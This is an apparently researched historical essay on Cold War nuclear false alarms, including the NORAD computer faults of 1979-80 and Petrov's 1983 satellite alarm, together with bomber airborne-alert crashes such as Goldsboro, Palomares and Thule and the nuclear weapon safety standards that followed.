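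By then ten fighters had taken off to defend against bombers, and the president's emergency command plane had taken off without him. Accounts differ about the nuclear forces. The Union of Concerned Scientists says that missile crews went on the highest alert and that bomber crews boarded their planes. Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft were active and that nobody had ordered a higher alert for any nuclear force. Brown's account is probably the better evidence, because he wrote it less than two weeks later in a secret report that Carter could have checked, although he also had an interest in reassuring Carter.

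NORAD never found out exactly what went wrong, although newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape. After four months of tests its commander, Hartinger (1980), wrote that engineers could not reproduce the failure, and he left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. Brown had already told Carter that a ban on connecting the test computer without advance warning had "eliminated" the possibility of a recurrence. The ban may have kept this particular fault from recurring, but NORAD's computers produced another false warning of an attack about seven months later.

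### Zeros and twos

NORAD constantly sent test messages to the other command posts to check that its lines were working. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. In the spring of 1980, a 46-cent chip in the equipment that assembled the messages began to fail and randomly replaced some of the zeros with twos, which turned the test messages into false warnings of an attack.

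The first sign came on 28 May, when the display at Strategic Air Command showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds and the backup site in Maryland showed 9,000. Nobody called a conference, but NORAD began a technical investigation. The failure on 3 June lasted much longer. Pavel Podvig used declassified documents to reconstruct it on his website, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2023). All times below are in Washington time.

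| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:25 a.m. | Strategic Air Command's display shows 2 submarine missiles, then 200 eighteen seconds later |
| 2:27 | Its duty controller sends all alert crews to their bombers and tankers to start the engines |
| 2:28 to 2:29 | NORAD reports that no sensor has detected anything, and the crews stop their engines but stay aboard |
| 2:31 | The same display shows 2,020 ICBMs |
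| 2:37 | The Pentagon's display shows 200 submarine missiles |
| 2:39 | The Pentagon's duty officer calls a missile display conference, and the display soon shows 220 ICBMs that have already landed |
| 2:49 | The duty officer raises the call to a threat assessment conference |
| 2:51 | Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| 2:54 | NORAD formally states that there is no attack |
| 2:57 to 2:58 | The conference ends, followed by Strategic Air Command's alert |

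The president's emergency plane had also taxied into position for takeoff. According to a fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) circulated two days later, an officer told the crew to hold because the submarine missiles had disappeared from the display.

In June, the officers had reason to distrust the numbers because the sensors showed nothing, the attack followed no sensible pattern, and the command posts were seeing different attacks. In November, only the first of these reasons had been so clear, because the test software produced a realistic attack and all the command posts received it. NORAD's own screen never showed the false missiles in June because it received its data by another route. NORAD could therefore say that it saw no attack, but at the time it had no display of what it was sending to everyone else.

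Podvig finds it hard to explain why the alarm lasted 33 minutes. NORAD had reported by 2:28 that there was no attack, and at 2:40 it again judged the data false, yet the Pentagon raised the level of the conference nine minutes later. Hart and Goldwater thought the duty officer did this to end the incident and make sure that everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig calls this explanation "way too generous". The change also sent the Pacific command plane into the air after the officers had concluded that there was no threat.

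The fault returned on 6 June. NORAD had put its computers back into their 3 June configuration to try to reproduce the error, and had added a program to catch it, but the program did not do so in time. Strategic Air Command's display showed 2,000 ICBMs, the Pentagon's showed 6 missiles, and bomber crews ran to their aircraft and started their engines again. NORAD immediately said it had no confidence in the displays. The emergency command plane stayed where it was, according to the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), and no threat assessment conference followed. Strategic Air Command still took 17 minutes to end its alert, even though the fault was already known.

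NORAD then switched to a backup computer with different hardware and software. Engineers blamed the chip, but in July Brown wrote to Carter that they could not make the suspect circuit fail again in tests, and Carter put an exclamation mark beside that sentence.

### The three o'clock telephone call

The best-known story about these alarms may not have happened as people tell it. Robert Gates, who had served on the White House staff and later ran the CIA, wrote in his memoirs that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. In Gates's account, Brzezinski was a minute away from phoning Carter when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems had detected no launches. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) dated the story to 9 November 1979.

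The hour and the numbers fit 3 June 1980 better, since that alarm began at 2:25 and the displays showed 200 missiles and then 2,020. But Odom's notes cast doubt on that night too. He told Brzezinski of the 3 June conference, "I monitored the call last night", and called it eerie, which would be a strange way to report it if he had woken Brzezinski three times. His memorandum of 6 June mentions the earlier alarm and does not suggest that Brzezinski took part. The night call of 3 October 1979 cannot be the source either, because Odom wrote then that he *could* have put Brzezinski and the president on the line. Gates was repeating what Brzezinski had told him, perhaps years after the event, and the story may combine more than one alarm.

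### Petrov's five missiles

The most famous Soviet false warning came from a sensor at a tense time. Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner on 1 September 1983, and NATO was preparing a nuclear exercise that worried Soviet leaders. Shortly after midnight on 26 September, a siren sounded in the bunker south of Moscow that controlled the *Oko* early-warning satellites. The computer reported the launch of one American ICBM, then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer in command, had to decide whether to believe it.

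Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) identified a likely cause in *False alarm, nuclear danger*. The satellite watched the American missile fields at a grazing angle, which its designers had chosen so that the atmosphere would absorb stray sunlight. That night the sun, the satellite and a missile base in Montana were in line. High clouds over the base could have reflected a burst of sunlight into the sensor, and further clouds would then have looked like further launches. Forden and colleagues call this a guess, but it fits the geometry and the apparent Soviet remedy. The next year the Soviet Union apparently began using a backup satellite in a different orbit, so that at least one of its two views of the missile fields would be free of reflections.

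Petrov thought that the United States would start a war only with a massive attack, not with five missiles. Soviet radars had not confirmed a launch either, although they could not have seen a missile until well after it took off. In the Los Angeles Times' *Russian who ‘saved the world’ recalls his decision as 50/50* (2015), he recalled telling his commander that the system was giving false information, though he was "only 50/50" himself. Neither Forden and colleagues nor Podvig mentions any movement of Soviet forces.

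Most of the detail behind the claim that Petrov prevented a nuclear war comes from his own later interviews. He is not the only source for the false alarm, however, because his superior, General Yuri Votintsev, made the incident public after the Soviet Union collapsed. A semi-official Russian history also mentions a serious false alarm but dates it to July 1983, which may be a mistake. Accounts differ on what Petrov did. Forden and colleagues say that he took no action, but according to the 2015 interview, he told his commander that the alarm was false.

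In an earlier article on Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2022), Podvig explains that the computer sent such alarms up the chain of command automatically, whether or not Petrov reported them, and that at least three more command centres stood between his and a decision. Podvig accepts Petrov's account and thinks it took courage to contradict a computer whose designers were proud that it made the assessment without people. But he is certain that someone higher up would have recognised the mistake. Even if nobody had, he argues, the General Staff would at most have issued a preliminary command that made retaliation possible, and would have fired only after nuclear explosions on Soviet soil.

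General Vladimir Dvorkin, a specialist on the Soviet missile forces, also played down Petrov's importance. But he thought the leaders would have waited for radar confirmation, a weaker safeguard than waiting for explosions. Both views depend on what Soviet launch policy was, which is disputed. If Blair was right that the Soviet Union planned to launch on warning, Petrov could have done much more harm by reporting that the attack was real. Podvig himself says nobody knows what would have happened if Petrov had confirmed the alarm.

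### The odds that an alarm is real

Petrov's reasoning and that of the NORAD officers can be put into a short calculation. Suppose that the warning system always detects a real attack. The chance that any given alarm is real is then

P = r / (r + f)

where r is the number of real attacks expected per year and f is the number of serious false alarms per year. Two is a reasonable figure for f. NORAD told Hart and Goldwater that its computers or communications sent out false information two or three times a year, and the four threat assessments in 18 months come to a similar rate. Nobody knows r, so the values here are only illustrations.

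Suppose that in quiet times one attack is expected per 1,000 years. Then r is 0.001, and P is 0.001 / 2.001, or about 1 in 2,000. An officer who dismissed every alarm would almost always be right. In a severe crisis, leaders might expect one attack per ten years. Then r is 0.1, and P is 0.1 / 2.1, or 1 in 21. The equipment is no worse, and the alarm is still probably false, but it is about 95 times as likely to be real as in quiet times. A president may find it very hard to do nothing when there is a 1 in 21 chance that the attack is real.

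A second sensor changes the odds further. Suppose, using invented figures, that it confirms the first sensor's warning in 99 of 100 real attacks but only 1 of 100 false alarms.

| What the officers know | Chance of a real attack in quiet times | Chance of a real attack in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| One alarm | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 21 |
| The second sensor shows nothing | about 1 in 200,000 | about 1 in 2,000 |
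| The second sensor agrees | about 1 in 21 | about 5 in 6 |

The middle row resembles the false alarms of November 1979 and June 1980. The sensors detected no attack, which would have been strong evidence against one even in a crisis. The greatest danger is in the bottom right corner, where two sensors are both wrong while leaders already expect war. Officers could dismiss the same two errors on an ordinary day, but in a crisis they would look like a real attack. None of the alarms described here reached that corner. In Petrov's case the satellites were wrong during a tense period, but the radars did not confirm their warning.

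The calculation also shows why officials could not simply teach their officers to ignore alarms. In the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), Brown told Carter that he did not want repeated false alarms to cause people to ignore a real one. Hart and Goldwater similarly asked whether the officers could have handled a real attack if stray data had come first and left them searching for a computer fault.

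### Did "human safeguards" work?

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the June alarms had "in no way" brought the United States close to nuclear war. The alarms came from a machine error, people found it, and nobody took an irreversible step. Hart and Goldwater also defended the decision to start the bombers' engines, because bombers have only minutes to escape an attack and would need many more orders before they could carry out their own.

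Brown took a similar view. In November 1979 he called the warning system "fundamentally sound", but by June 1980 he considered the situation "very serious" and said the new failures had weakened his confidence in the computers. He warned Carter that an unrelated fault might one day cause another false alert. But he wrote that there was "no chance that any irretrievable actions would be taken" as long as there were "human safeguards", meaning people who read the data and judged it.

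Sagan answered that the people had been working under favourable conditions. He argued that if Soviet missile tests had been under way at the time, or if there had been serious political tension with Moscow, officials might have been jumpier and launched the bombers or done something worse. The first possibility was plausible, since Soviet test missiles had caused the threat assessment of March 1980, less than three months before the chip failed. If the two had coincided, officers checking the sensors for reassurance would have found real missiles in the air, though only a few. Sagan also thought the Pentagon had learned too little, because it blamed cheap chips and wrong tapes instead of the way it had designed and run the system.

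Blair was concerned about the war plan. Earlier procedures had called for confirmation that a Soviet attack was in progress or had already happened, and he thought the launch-under-attack option weakened this safeguard. A person has a better chance of catching a computer's error in an hour than in five minutes.

Podvig doubts that human judgment is as separate from the machines as Brown suggested. In June the officers had sensor data showing no attack, but they still followed their checklists for half an hour because a display showed random numbers. The people who wrote those checklists had assumed that the Soviet Union might attack at any minute. Podvig thinks this assumption shaped the officers' judgment as well as their instructions, and that the officers had no option to report that they distrusted the display and did not know why it was showing those numbers.

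The senators have the better case on the narrow question of how close the false warnings of 1979 and 1980 came to causing a war. The president was never brought into a conference in those years, and the officers reached the right answer every time. But this record cannot support Brown's claim of "no chance". There were only four threat assessments in a year and a half, and in both of the computer failures the sensors showed no attack and the two countries were not in a military confrontation. False warnings during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 also did not cause a war, which is some evidence from a real crisis, but the United States then had no option in its war plan for launching missiles on warning.

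Odom had listened to several of the calls and wanted an outside inquiry. In June 1980 he told Brzezinski, in *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies*, that the military "cannot be left to review the problems alone". He compared the nuclear war plan with the German and Russian plans of 1914, which nobody could reverse once they had begun. Better judgment by duty officers would not give a president more than the few minutes to decide that NORAD's warning allowed. Odom's remedy was a command system that could survive an attack, so that a president could respond "at a time of our choosing".

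### When one side's precautions alarm the other

Soviet leaders learned of the November alarm from the press, if not earlier from their own intelligence. On 13 November 1979 the Soviet ambassador delivered a message from Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, and Secretary of State Vance passed it to Carter (Vance 1979). Brezhnev wrote that the false signal was "fraught with a tremendous danger" and that such errors must be excluded, "not 99 but all 100 per cent". He was especially troubled by reports that neither Carter nor Brown had heard about the alarm at the time. He wrote that the world could find itself on the edge of a precipice without American leaders knowing.

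American officials were unsure whether Brezhnev meant what he said in his message. NATO was about to decide on new nuclear missiles in Europe, and the Soviet news agency soon published the same complaints. Odom, in *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, called the message the "opening shot in a propaganda campaign" and recommended a sharp reply. Marshall Shulman, the State Department's senior adviser on Soviet affairs, thought the Americans could hardly blame the Soviet Union for worrying. He told Vance that such alerts were not rare and that the "complacency" about them disturbed him. The United States sent the sharper version of the reply, which called Brezhnev's message "inaccurate and unacceptable" and said that American forces were under reliable control. The Soviet government answered that a "profound and natural concern" had prompted its message.

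Brezhnev may have had a point, even if he was making propaganda. In June 1980 journalists asked Pentagon officials whether a false alert could set off a "chain reaction" if Soviet duty officers saw American forces preparing. An official would not rule it out and said, "I hope they have as secure a system as we do."

A computer fault could falsely show an attack, and American bomber crews would start their engines as a precaution. Soviet intelligence would see the bombers preparing without knowing why, so Soviet commanders would raise the readiness of their own forces. American intelligence would then see Soviet forces preparing for war, which would seem to confirm the original warning. But this would not be independent confirmation, because the false alarm itself had caused the Soviet preparations. In a crisis, when both sides are already watching for such preparations, the situation could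 move from the top of the right-hand column in the table towards the bottom even if no second sensor malfunctioned.

Nothing in the record of 1979 and 1980 shows that this happened. Starting an engine is also easy to reverse, which is why Hart and Goldwater thought it prudent. After June 1980 the Pentagon still made the first step harder to trigger. Until then, Strategic Air Command's duty officer was instructed to alert the crews on any indication of attack. Under the new instructions, the officer would in most conditions first compare NORAD's data with data coming directly from the sensors. That comparison would catch another chip failure before the crews reached their aircraft, but not a fault in the sensors themselves, such as the one Petrov faced three years later.

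## What did keeping weapons loaded and ready do to accident risk?

The crews who started their bombers' engines in June 1980 were waiting on the ground. Until January 1968, Strategic Air Command also kept bombers carrying hydrogen bombs in the air around the clock. This practice, called *airborne alert*, protected part of the force from a surprise attack on its bases without forcing a president to decide within minutes whether to launch. But five of the armed B-52s crashed.

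### Twelve bombers in the air

The command began with ground alert. From October 1957, some crews lived beside loaded bombers, ready to take off within 15 minutes, and by July 1961 half the bombers were on this duty, according to an official history by Strategic Air Command (1991). Fifteen minutes might still be too long, and General Thomas Power, who took over the command in 1957, wanted some bombers where no missile could hit them. He told Congress in 1959 that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had to know "that he cannot strike this country with impunity".

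In a test that spring, one unit kept five B-52s in the air at all times. Each crew flew for 24 hours, and tankers refuelled the bombers in flight. By early 1961 crews had flown more than 6,000 such missions. The best-known phase, Operation Chrome Dome, usually kept about a dozen bombers in the air, but flights peaked at 75 a day during the Cuban missile crisis, according to Air Force Global Strike Command. The official history lists the number of bombers in the air and ICBMs on alert at the end of each year.

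| End of year | B-52s on airborne alert | ICBMs on alert |
|---|---|---|
| 1961 | 10 | 26 |
| 1962 | 12 | 143 |
| 1963 | 11 | 426 |
| 1964 | 9 | 864 |
| 1965 | 12 | 829 |
| 1966 | 3 | 887 |
| 1967 | 4 | 955 |
| 1968 | 0 | 978 |

The expected number of crashes is the crash rate per hour times the hours flown. Keeping twelve bombers aloft all year takes about 105,000 flight hours, whether or not an attack is likely. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Perils of Chrome Dome* (2011) counts five B-52 crashes connected with these missions between January 1961 and January 1968. If the year-end figures are typical, bombers spent roughly 530,000 hours on airborne alert in those seven years, or about 107,000 hours per crash. At that rate, the Air Force should have expected to lose about one bomber a year with twelve aloft, and one every three years with four. This estimate is crude because it leaves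 out the extra flights of the Cuban crisis and includes a bomber that was on its way home to Georgia when a blizzard tore off its tail.

### Plutonium in every bomb

Crashes became more serious once designers sealed the nuclear material inside the bombs. In 1957 a B-36 bomber approaching an air base in New Mexico accidentally dropped a bomb through its closed bomb bay doors. The ordinary explosive went off and left a crater 25 feet wide, but the capsule of nuclear material was separate from the bomb and still on the aircraft. *Sealed-pit* weapons, named after their built-in core of plutonium or enriched uranium, let crews fly for a whole day without assembling anything before an attack. This suited a force that had to be, in the words of a 1958 paper for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, "fully armed and ready for instant implementation of emergency war plans".

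The Joint Chiefs called the risk of an accidental nuclear detonation "negligible", and a briefing officer told President Eisenhower that it "approaches zero". Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, warned that even without a nuclear detonation, a crash could set off the weapon's explosive, which would scatter plutonium well beyond the blast. The authorities might then have to evacuate people and clean up the land. The National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014) describes these exchanges.

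Designers tried to prevent accidental nuclear explosions by requiring *one-point safety*, which meant that a warhead would produce almost no nuclear yield if its explosive was set off at any single point. The explosive itself could still go off, and the Drell panel reported to the House Armed Services Committee that ordinary high explosive was very likely to detonate in some aircraft fires and crashes. A one-point-safe bomb could therefore contaminate a village. Insensitive explosives later reduced the danger, but they had only about two-thirds as much energy per pound, so warheads that used them had to be heavier or less powerful.

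The engineers knew about the trade-off between readiness and safety. A 1959 Sandia study, apparently drafted by the physicist Carl Carlson, said that high readiness made safety "fundamentally a matter of playing percentages". It also warned that an accident "might be mistaken for the opening round of an unannounced nuclear war".

### Goldsboro, January 1961

On 18 January 1961, Strategic Air Command received permission to announce the flights as long as it called them training. Six days later, one of the bombers broke up over North Carolina. *Accident Report of B52G Aircraft Crash Near Seymour Johnson Air Force Base* (Bickelman, 1961) describes what investigators from Sandia and other agencies found. During refuelling over the Atlantic, the tanker's crew noticed fuel leaking from the B-52's right wing. The leak grew, and the aircraft lost 37,000 pounds of fuel in two minutes. The pilot was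 testing the controls at about 10,000 feet before landing when part of the wing apparently came off. Five of the eight men aboard survived.

Two Mark 39 hydrogen bombs fell near Goldsboro. Each had a yield of about 4 megatons, more than 250 times that of the Hiroshima bomb. The surviving crew reported that every switch was on "safe" when they bailed out.

In a wartime drop, the crew would pull out the safing pins with a lanyard that ran to the cockpit, and set a low-voltage *arm/safe switch* inside the bomb to "arm". The remaining steps were automatic. As the bomb left its rack, arming rods would pull out and start a small generator, whose pulse would activate a low-voltage battery. A parachute would open, a timer would run, and an air-pressure switch would close. Once the timer finished, a high-voltage battery would supply the power for firing. The investigators compared this sequence with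 the state of the bombs they recovered.

| Step | Bomb whose parachute opened | Bomb that fell freely |
|---|---|---|
| Safing pins withdrawn | Yes | Yes |
| Arming rods pulled out | Yes | Yes |
| Low-voltage battery activated | Yes | Yes |
| Timer | Ran to the end | Stopped at impact after 12 to 15 seconds |
| High-voltage battery activated | Yes | No |
| Arm/safe switch | At "safe" | Indicator at "arm", but contacts never closed |
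| Valve released tritium into the core | No | No |

The bomb with the open parachute landed upright, with its nose 18 inches into the soil. Its pressure switch had also closed. As the aircraft broke up, the forces had pulled the lanyard and withdrawn the pins, as a crew member would have done in war. Everything up to the arm/safe switch then worked normally.

The bomb that fell freely hit the ground before its timer could finish. Its explosive did not detonate, but the bomb broke apart and buried itself so deeply that the Air Force never recovered one piece, which contained uranium. The bomb's arm/safe switch alarmed people because its indicator read "arm", but investigators concluded that the impact had turned the indicator and wrecked the switch, and that the electrical contacts had never moved to the armed position.

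People have disagreed about how close the parachuted bomb came to exploding. Bickelman wrote that the safety features of both bombs had behaved normally. Parker Jones, a safety supervisor at Sandia, reviewed the case in 1969 and concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented "a major catastrophe", according to the Los Angeles Times' *H-bomb nearly detonated on East Coast in 1961, author writes* (2013). Robert McNamara said that only "the failure of two wires to cross" had prevented a nuclear explosion. But ibiblio's *Brush with Catastrophe?* reports that Dietrich Schroeer, a physicist at the University of North Carolina, doubted that either bomb could have gone off by accident.

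Some of the disagreement comes from how people count safeguards. The physicist Ralph Lapp wrote in 1961 that the fall had set off five of a bomb's six safety mechanisms. Counting all five as failed barriers is misleading, because the timer, batteries and pressure switch were supposed to operate whenever the bomb fell from an aircraft and could not distinguish a crash from an attack. Only the pins and the arm/safe switch depended on someone deciding to use the bomb, and the crash had removed the pins. Jones made a similar point when he wrote that a disintegrating B-52 was likely to release its bombs in "a near normal fashion". He concluded that the Mark 39 was not safe enough for airborne alert.

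The sceptics could point to a high-voltage safing switch, which the investigators also found in the "safe" position. If it worked independently of the arm/safe switch, the bomb had more protection than Jones's conclusion suggests. But Bickelman credited only the arm/safe switch with preventing the detonation, and so did the analysts in Sandia's other report on the crash, as the National Security Archive (2022) notes.

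Jones's account of the bomb is therefore probably right, but it does not establish how likely an explosion was. That depended on the chance that the last switch would fail, which nobody knew. Switches of the same type had failed in other incidents, according to the National Security Archive's 2014 account, so the chance was not negligible.

### Palomares and Thule

Airborne alert continued, and in March 1961 another B-52 lost cabin pressure, ran out of fuel and crashed in California with two bombs aboard, neither of which exploded. In January 1964 a B-52 crashed in a blizzard in Maryland, leaving two more bombs in the snow.

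On 17 January 1966, a B-52 carrying four nuclear bombs came in slightly too fast for its third refuelling and struck the tanker's boom over the coast of Spain. Seven men died. Three of the bombs landed around the village of Palomares. The conventional explosive went off in two of them according to Strategic Air Command, or in all three according to the National Security Archive. There was no nuclear explosion, but the blasts spread plutonium, and the Americans shipped away 1,400 tons of soil and vegetation. The Navy recovered the fourth bomb from the seabed after 80 days.

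Two years later, on 21 January 1968, a crew member on a B-52 near Thule in north-western Greenland put spare seat cushions too close to a heat source. The cushions caught fire, smoke filled the cabin, and the crew bailed out. One man died. The bomber crashed on the sea ice, and its four bombs, which contained more than 13 pounds of plutonium, broke up. Clean-up crews worked in temperatures around minus 25 degrees Fahrenheit, and the United States removed 237,000 cubic feet of contaminated ice, snow and water. Greenland belonged to Denmark, whose policy banned nuclear weapons from its territory.

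Scott Sagan argued in *The Limits of Safety* that something worse than contamination could have happened at Thule. The base had a large radar for detecting missiles coming over the Arctic, and planners expected the Soviet Union to attack the radar at the start of a war. If its signal stopped, officers in the United States would not know whether a cable had broken or a warhead had destroyed the station. Strategic Air Command therefore kept a B-52 flying above the station at all hours so that the crew could report what had happened.

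This extra check could prevent a false warning. If the radar went silent but the bomber's crew saw an undamaged base, officers could look for a technical fault. If the radar and the bomber both went silent, they would have good reason to suspect an attack. But a bomber that crashed into the radar would silence both at once. If one of its bombs then exploded, there would also be a nuclear explosion where planners expected the war to begin, and officers would have little time to work out that the bomb was American.

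One accident could defeat both the radar and the bomber, just as one accident could defeat both bomb switches. Carlson had warned in general terms in 1959 that an accident might look like an attack, and a flight meant to clarify warnings had created a specific way for that to happen.

The actual crash did not come close to starting a war. The radar kept working, none of the bombs produced a nuclear yield, and the crew had been attempting an emergency landing at Thule, so people at the base knew the aircraft was in trouble. The two countries were also not in a crisis. Sagan's argument is about what the arrangement made possible, and it requires a much less likely crash than the one that occurred.

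### Missiles waiting in their silos

Missiles on alert do not fly, which removes the main cause of the bomber accidents. But people still have to maintain them while they are armed and ready.

On 5 December 1964, two airmen went to a Minuteman silo in South Dakota to repair its security system. One of them pulled out a fuse with a screwdriver, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fifty-Three Years Ago, Minuteman I Disaster Averted*. Removing and replacing the fuse fired a small rocket near the top of the missile. The cone holding the 1.2-megaton warhead came loose and fell 75 feet to the silo floor. The impact tore away the batteries, leaving the warhead without power. All the safety devices worked, according to the Defense Department's summary in *The Broken Arrow Project*.

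The Air Force was ready to remove the warhead from the silo without waiting for outside experts, until an official from one of the weapons laboratories advised against it. In *Report of Minuteman Accident Involving a Mk 11 Re-entry Vehicle*, Petersen (1965) was particularly concerned that static electricity from the crane might set something off. Technicians electrically isolated the warhead and lifted it out in a nylon cargo net. The investigators recommended that the laboratories send experts to future accidents "whether requested or not".

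The accident near Damascus, Arkansas, in September 1980 was far more violent. The Titan II was larger than the Atlas and much quicker to launch. It could launch within about a minute because it was kept filled with liquid fuel and oxidiser, which ignite on contact, so every repair took place beside tons of explosive propellant. A repairman dropped a heavy wrench socket, which fell down the silo, bounced and punctured a fuel tank. More than eight hours later the leaking vapour exploded. The blast killed one airman, injured 21 people, and threw the 9-megaton warhead out of the silo. The Air Force recovered the warhead intact, with no radioactive contamination. Eric Schlosser built his book *Command and Control* around the accident.

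### What changed after 1968

Airborne alert ended the day after the Thule crash in 1968. The Drell panel reported in 1990 that no American nuclear weapon had scattered plutonium in an accident since then. No accident before or after that change produced a nuclear yield.

For plutonium contamination, the comparison is good evidence that the flights had been dangerous, because keeping bombs on the ground removes the risk of an accident in the air. If the Air Force had kept four bombers aloft until 1990 and continued to lose them at the earlier rate, about seven more would have crashed. But ending the flights cannot explain the whole improvement. Two accidents on the ground in 1958 had also caused contamination, and the number of bombers on ground alert later fell from 519 at the end of 1961 to 166 at the end of 1968. Palomares and Thule also prompted a review that led to the one-in-a-million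 safety standard.

The accident record is weak evidence about the chance of a nuclear explosion, because no accident caused one either before or after 1968. The five B-52s that crashed carried 14 bombs. If each bomb had had a 1 in 100 chance of exploding in its crash, independently of the others, there would still have been an 87 percent chance that none exploded. The 14 safe outcomes therefore cannot distinguish a fairly dangerous bomb from one that meets the one-in-a-million standard. Only engineering evidence can do that, and it was not reassuring. In the mid-1970s Sandia's engineers listed the type of bomb lost at Palomares among four weapons that needed urgent attention. The Drell panel warned that a successful and lucky record must not "breed complacency", and it wanted designers to prove that weapons were safe instead of relying on a lack of evidence that they were unsafe.

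The flights had a real benefit, because a few bombers would survive even a surprise attack, and the Soviet Union knew it. McNamara argued that there would be a "more stable balance of terror" if both sides had forces that could survive a first strike. The flights also impressed Khrushchev, who later wrote that about 20 percent of Strategic Air Command's aircraft had stayed aloft during the Cuban crisis. The true share was much smaller, since 75 bombers were less than 5 percent of the command's bombers at the end of that year. The official history lists no crashes during that surge, but it also leaves out Goldsboro when it says that alert operations ran "without incident" until Palomares.

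The benefit of keeping bombers in the air shrank as the missile force grew. At the end of 1961, ten airborne bombers were a large addition to 26 missiles on alert. Four years later, twelve bombers were in the air, but 829 missiles were on alert, most of them in hardened silos, and submarines carried more. The risk of a crash per hour of flying was about the same, but the bombers added much less to the country's ability to retaliate. The case for the flights had been reasonable in 1961 but was weak by 1965.

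The Air Force cut the number of bombers in the air to about four in the mid-1960s. Air & Space Forces Magazine places this cut before Palomares, but the year-end figures suggest it came afterwards. The official history says the two accidents helped end airborne alert but would not have been enough on their own. The flights had become too expensive, and missiles had made them less necessary. Loaded bombers remained beside their runways until September 1991. In 1990, the Drell panel was still urging the government to fit all their bombs with explosives that would not detonate in a fire.

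## How did secrecy delay repairs to unsafe weapons?

After airborne alert ended in 1968, Strategic Air Command kept loaded bombers beside its runways. Some of the bombers' weapons did not meet the safety standards that the government adopted that year, and engineers at the Sandia laboratory began warning officials about these weapons in 1974. The W69 warhead, which caused the greatest concern, stayed on alert until June 1990, about two weeks after newspapers reported its problems. Secrecy probably contributed to the delay, but it was not the only cause, and officials repaired some other secret flaws quickly.

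### The standards of 1968

The standards came from Carl Walske, who chaired the Military Liaison Committee, the Pentagon's link with the Atomic Energy Commission. The commission was the civilian agency responsible for designing and building the weapons. Before 1968, a typical requirement put the chance of a premature nuclear detonation at one in a million but left out the unit. According to Stevens, Walske worried that someone might apply the figure to each weapon. With about 10,000 weapons, the risk for the whole country would then be 1 in 100, which nobody in authority could accept.

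Walske therefore set separate limits for ordinary conditions and for accidents. In normal storage, transport and handling, the chance of a premature nuclear detonation could not exceed 1 in a billion over a weapon's lifetime, which lowered the total for 10,000 weapons to 1 in 100,000. In a fire or a crash, it could not exceed 1 in a million for each weapon exposed. He also set a limit for one-point safety. If the explosive went off at any single point, the chance of a nuclear yield above the equivalent of four pounds of TNT could not exceed 1 in a million, and the warhead's basic design had to ensure this without a separate safing device. Walske set no limit for scattered plutonium, and there was still none in 1990.

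In 1972 engineers at Sandia developed a system that could meet the accident limit. They put the electrical parts that set off the warhead behind a barrier to keep out stray energy. Power can pass only through two switches called *strong links*. One closes when it receives a coded signal from the crew, and the other when it senses the motion of a weapon in flight. A burning cable might deliver 28 volts, but it is very unlikely to produce the right code. Tests gave the engineers confidence that a single strong link would fail in fewer than 1 in 1,000 accidents. If the two links fail independently, both would fail in fewer than 1 in a million.

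A very hot fire might defeat both strong-link switches at once, so the engineers added a *weak link*. This is a part that the warhead needs in order to detonate, such as a capacitor, and it fails at a lower temperature than the switches. A fire should therefore disable the warhead before it defeats the switches. The Drell panel told the House Armed Services Committee that the whole system was relatively simple and inexpensive, but only 52 percent of American weapons had it at the beginning of 1990.

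The other main improvement was *insensitive high explosive*, which is much harder to set off by accident. The figures below come from *Nuclear Warhead Safety* (Drell, Foster and Townes, 1990), an extract from the panel's report.

| What it takes to cause a detonation | Conventional explosive | Insensitive explosive |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest starting charge | about 0.001 ounces | more than 4 ounces |
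| Shock pressure | 20 kilobars | 90 kilobars |
| Impact speed | 100 miles per hour | 1,200 to 1,300 miles per hour |

If the explosive in a typical warhead detonates, it can spread plutonium over about 100 square kilometres downwind, while a fire without a detonation contaminates about one square kilometre.

In 1983, officials weighed this benefit against the explosive's lower energy when they chose the design of the W88, a warhead for the Navy's new Trident II submarine missile. Insensitive explosive would have required slightly smaller yields, a range about 10 percent shorter, or seven warheads on each missile instead of eight. They chose conventional explosive, partly because they thought the safety benefit was minor for missiles that the Navy handled in isolated places. The warheads sat in a ring around a rocket motor whose propellant could itself detonate. By 1990 the Drell panel was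 much less sure that this arrangement was safe and wanted the government to consider a redesign.

### Sixteen years of warnings

The W69 was the warhead of the Short-Range Attack Missile (SRAM), which bombers carried on ground alert. It was about two-thirds of the way through development when Walske issued his standards, and it entered service in 1972, before strong and weak links were available. In *Assessment of the Safety of U.S. Nuclear Weapons*, Kidder (1991) graded every American warhead from A to D for Congress. The W69 got a D because it had neither the new electrical system nor insensitive explosive.

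Such a warhead was especially worrying near fuel and running engines. The Drell panel described two possible accidents: a fire aboard a bomber during an engine-start drill, and another aircraft crashing into a loaded bomber near the runway. Either might scatter plutonium from the warhead or even cause a nuclear explosion. The false warnings of June 1980 had led alert crews to start their engines twice in four days.

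By the end of 1973, Robert Peurifoy, a manager at Sandia, had concluded that the older weapons carried by aircraft were a serious risk. In February 1974, a colleague presented a plan to refit them to Sandia's senior managers. Some were indifferent. Others objected that a refit would imply that Sandia had been imperfect, that new weapons would eventually replace the old ones, and that the money would be better spent on research.

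Peurifoy's superior, Glenn Fowler, took the matter to Washington anyway. On 15 November 1974 he wrote to Major General Ernest Graves, who oversaw weapons work at the Atomic Energy Commission. Fowler recommended retiring or refitting seven types of air-delivered weapon between 1975 and 1985. In the meantime, he wanted the secretary of defense informed of the risk and the weapons kept on quick-reaction alert only for missions "absolutely required for national security reasons".

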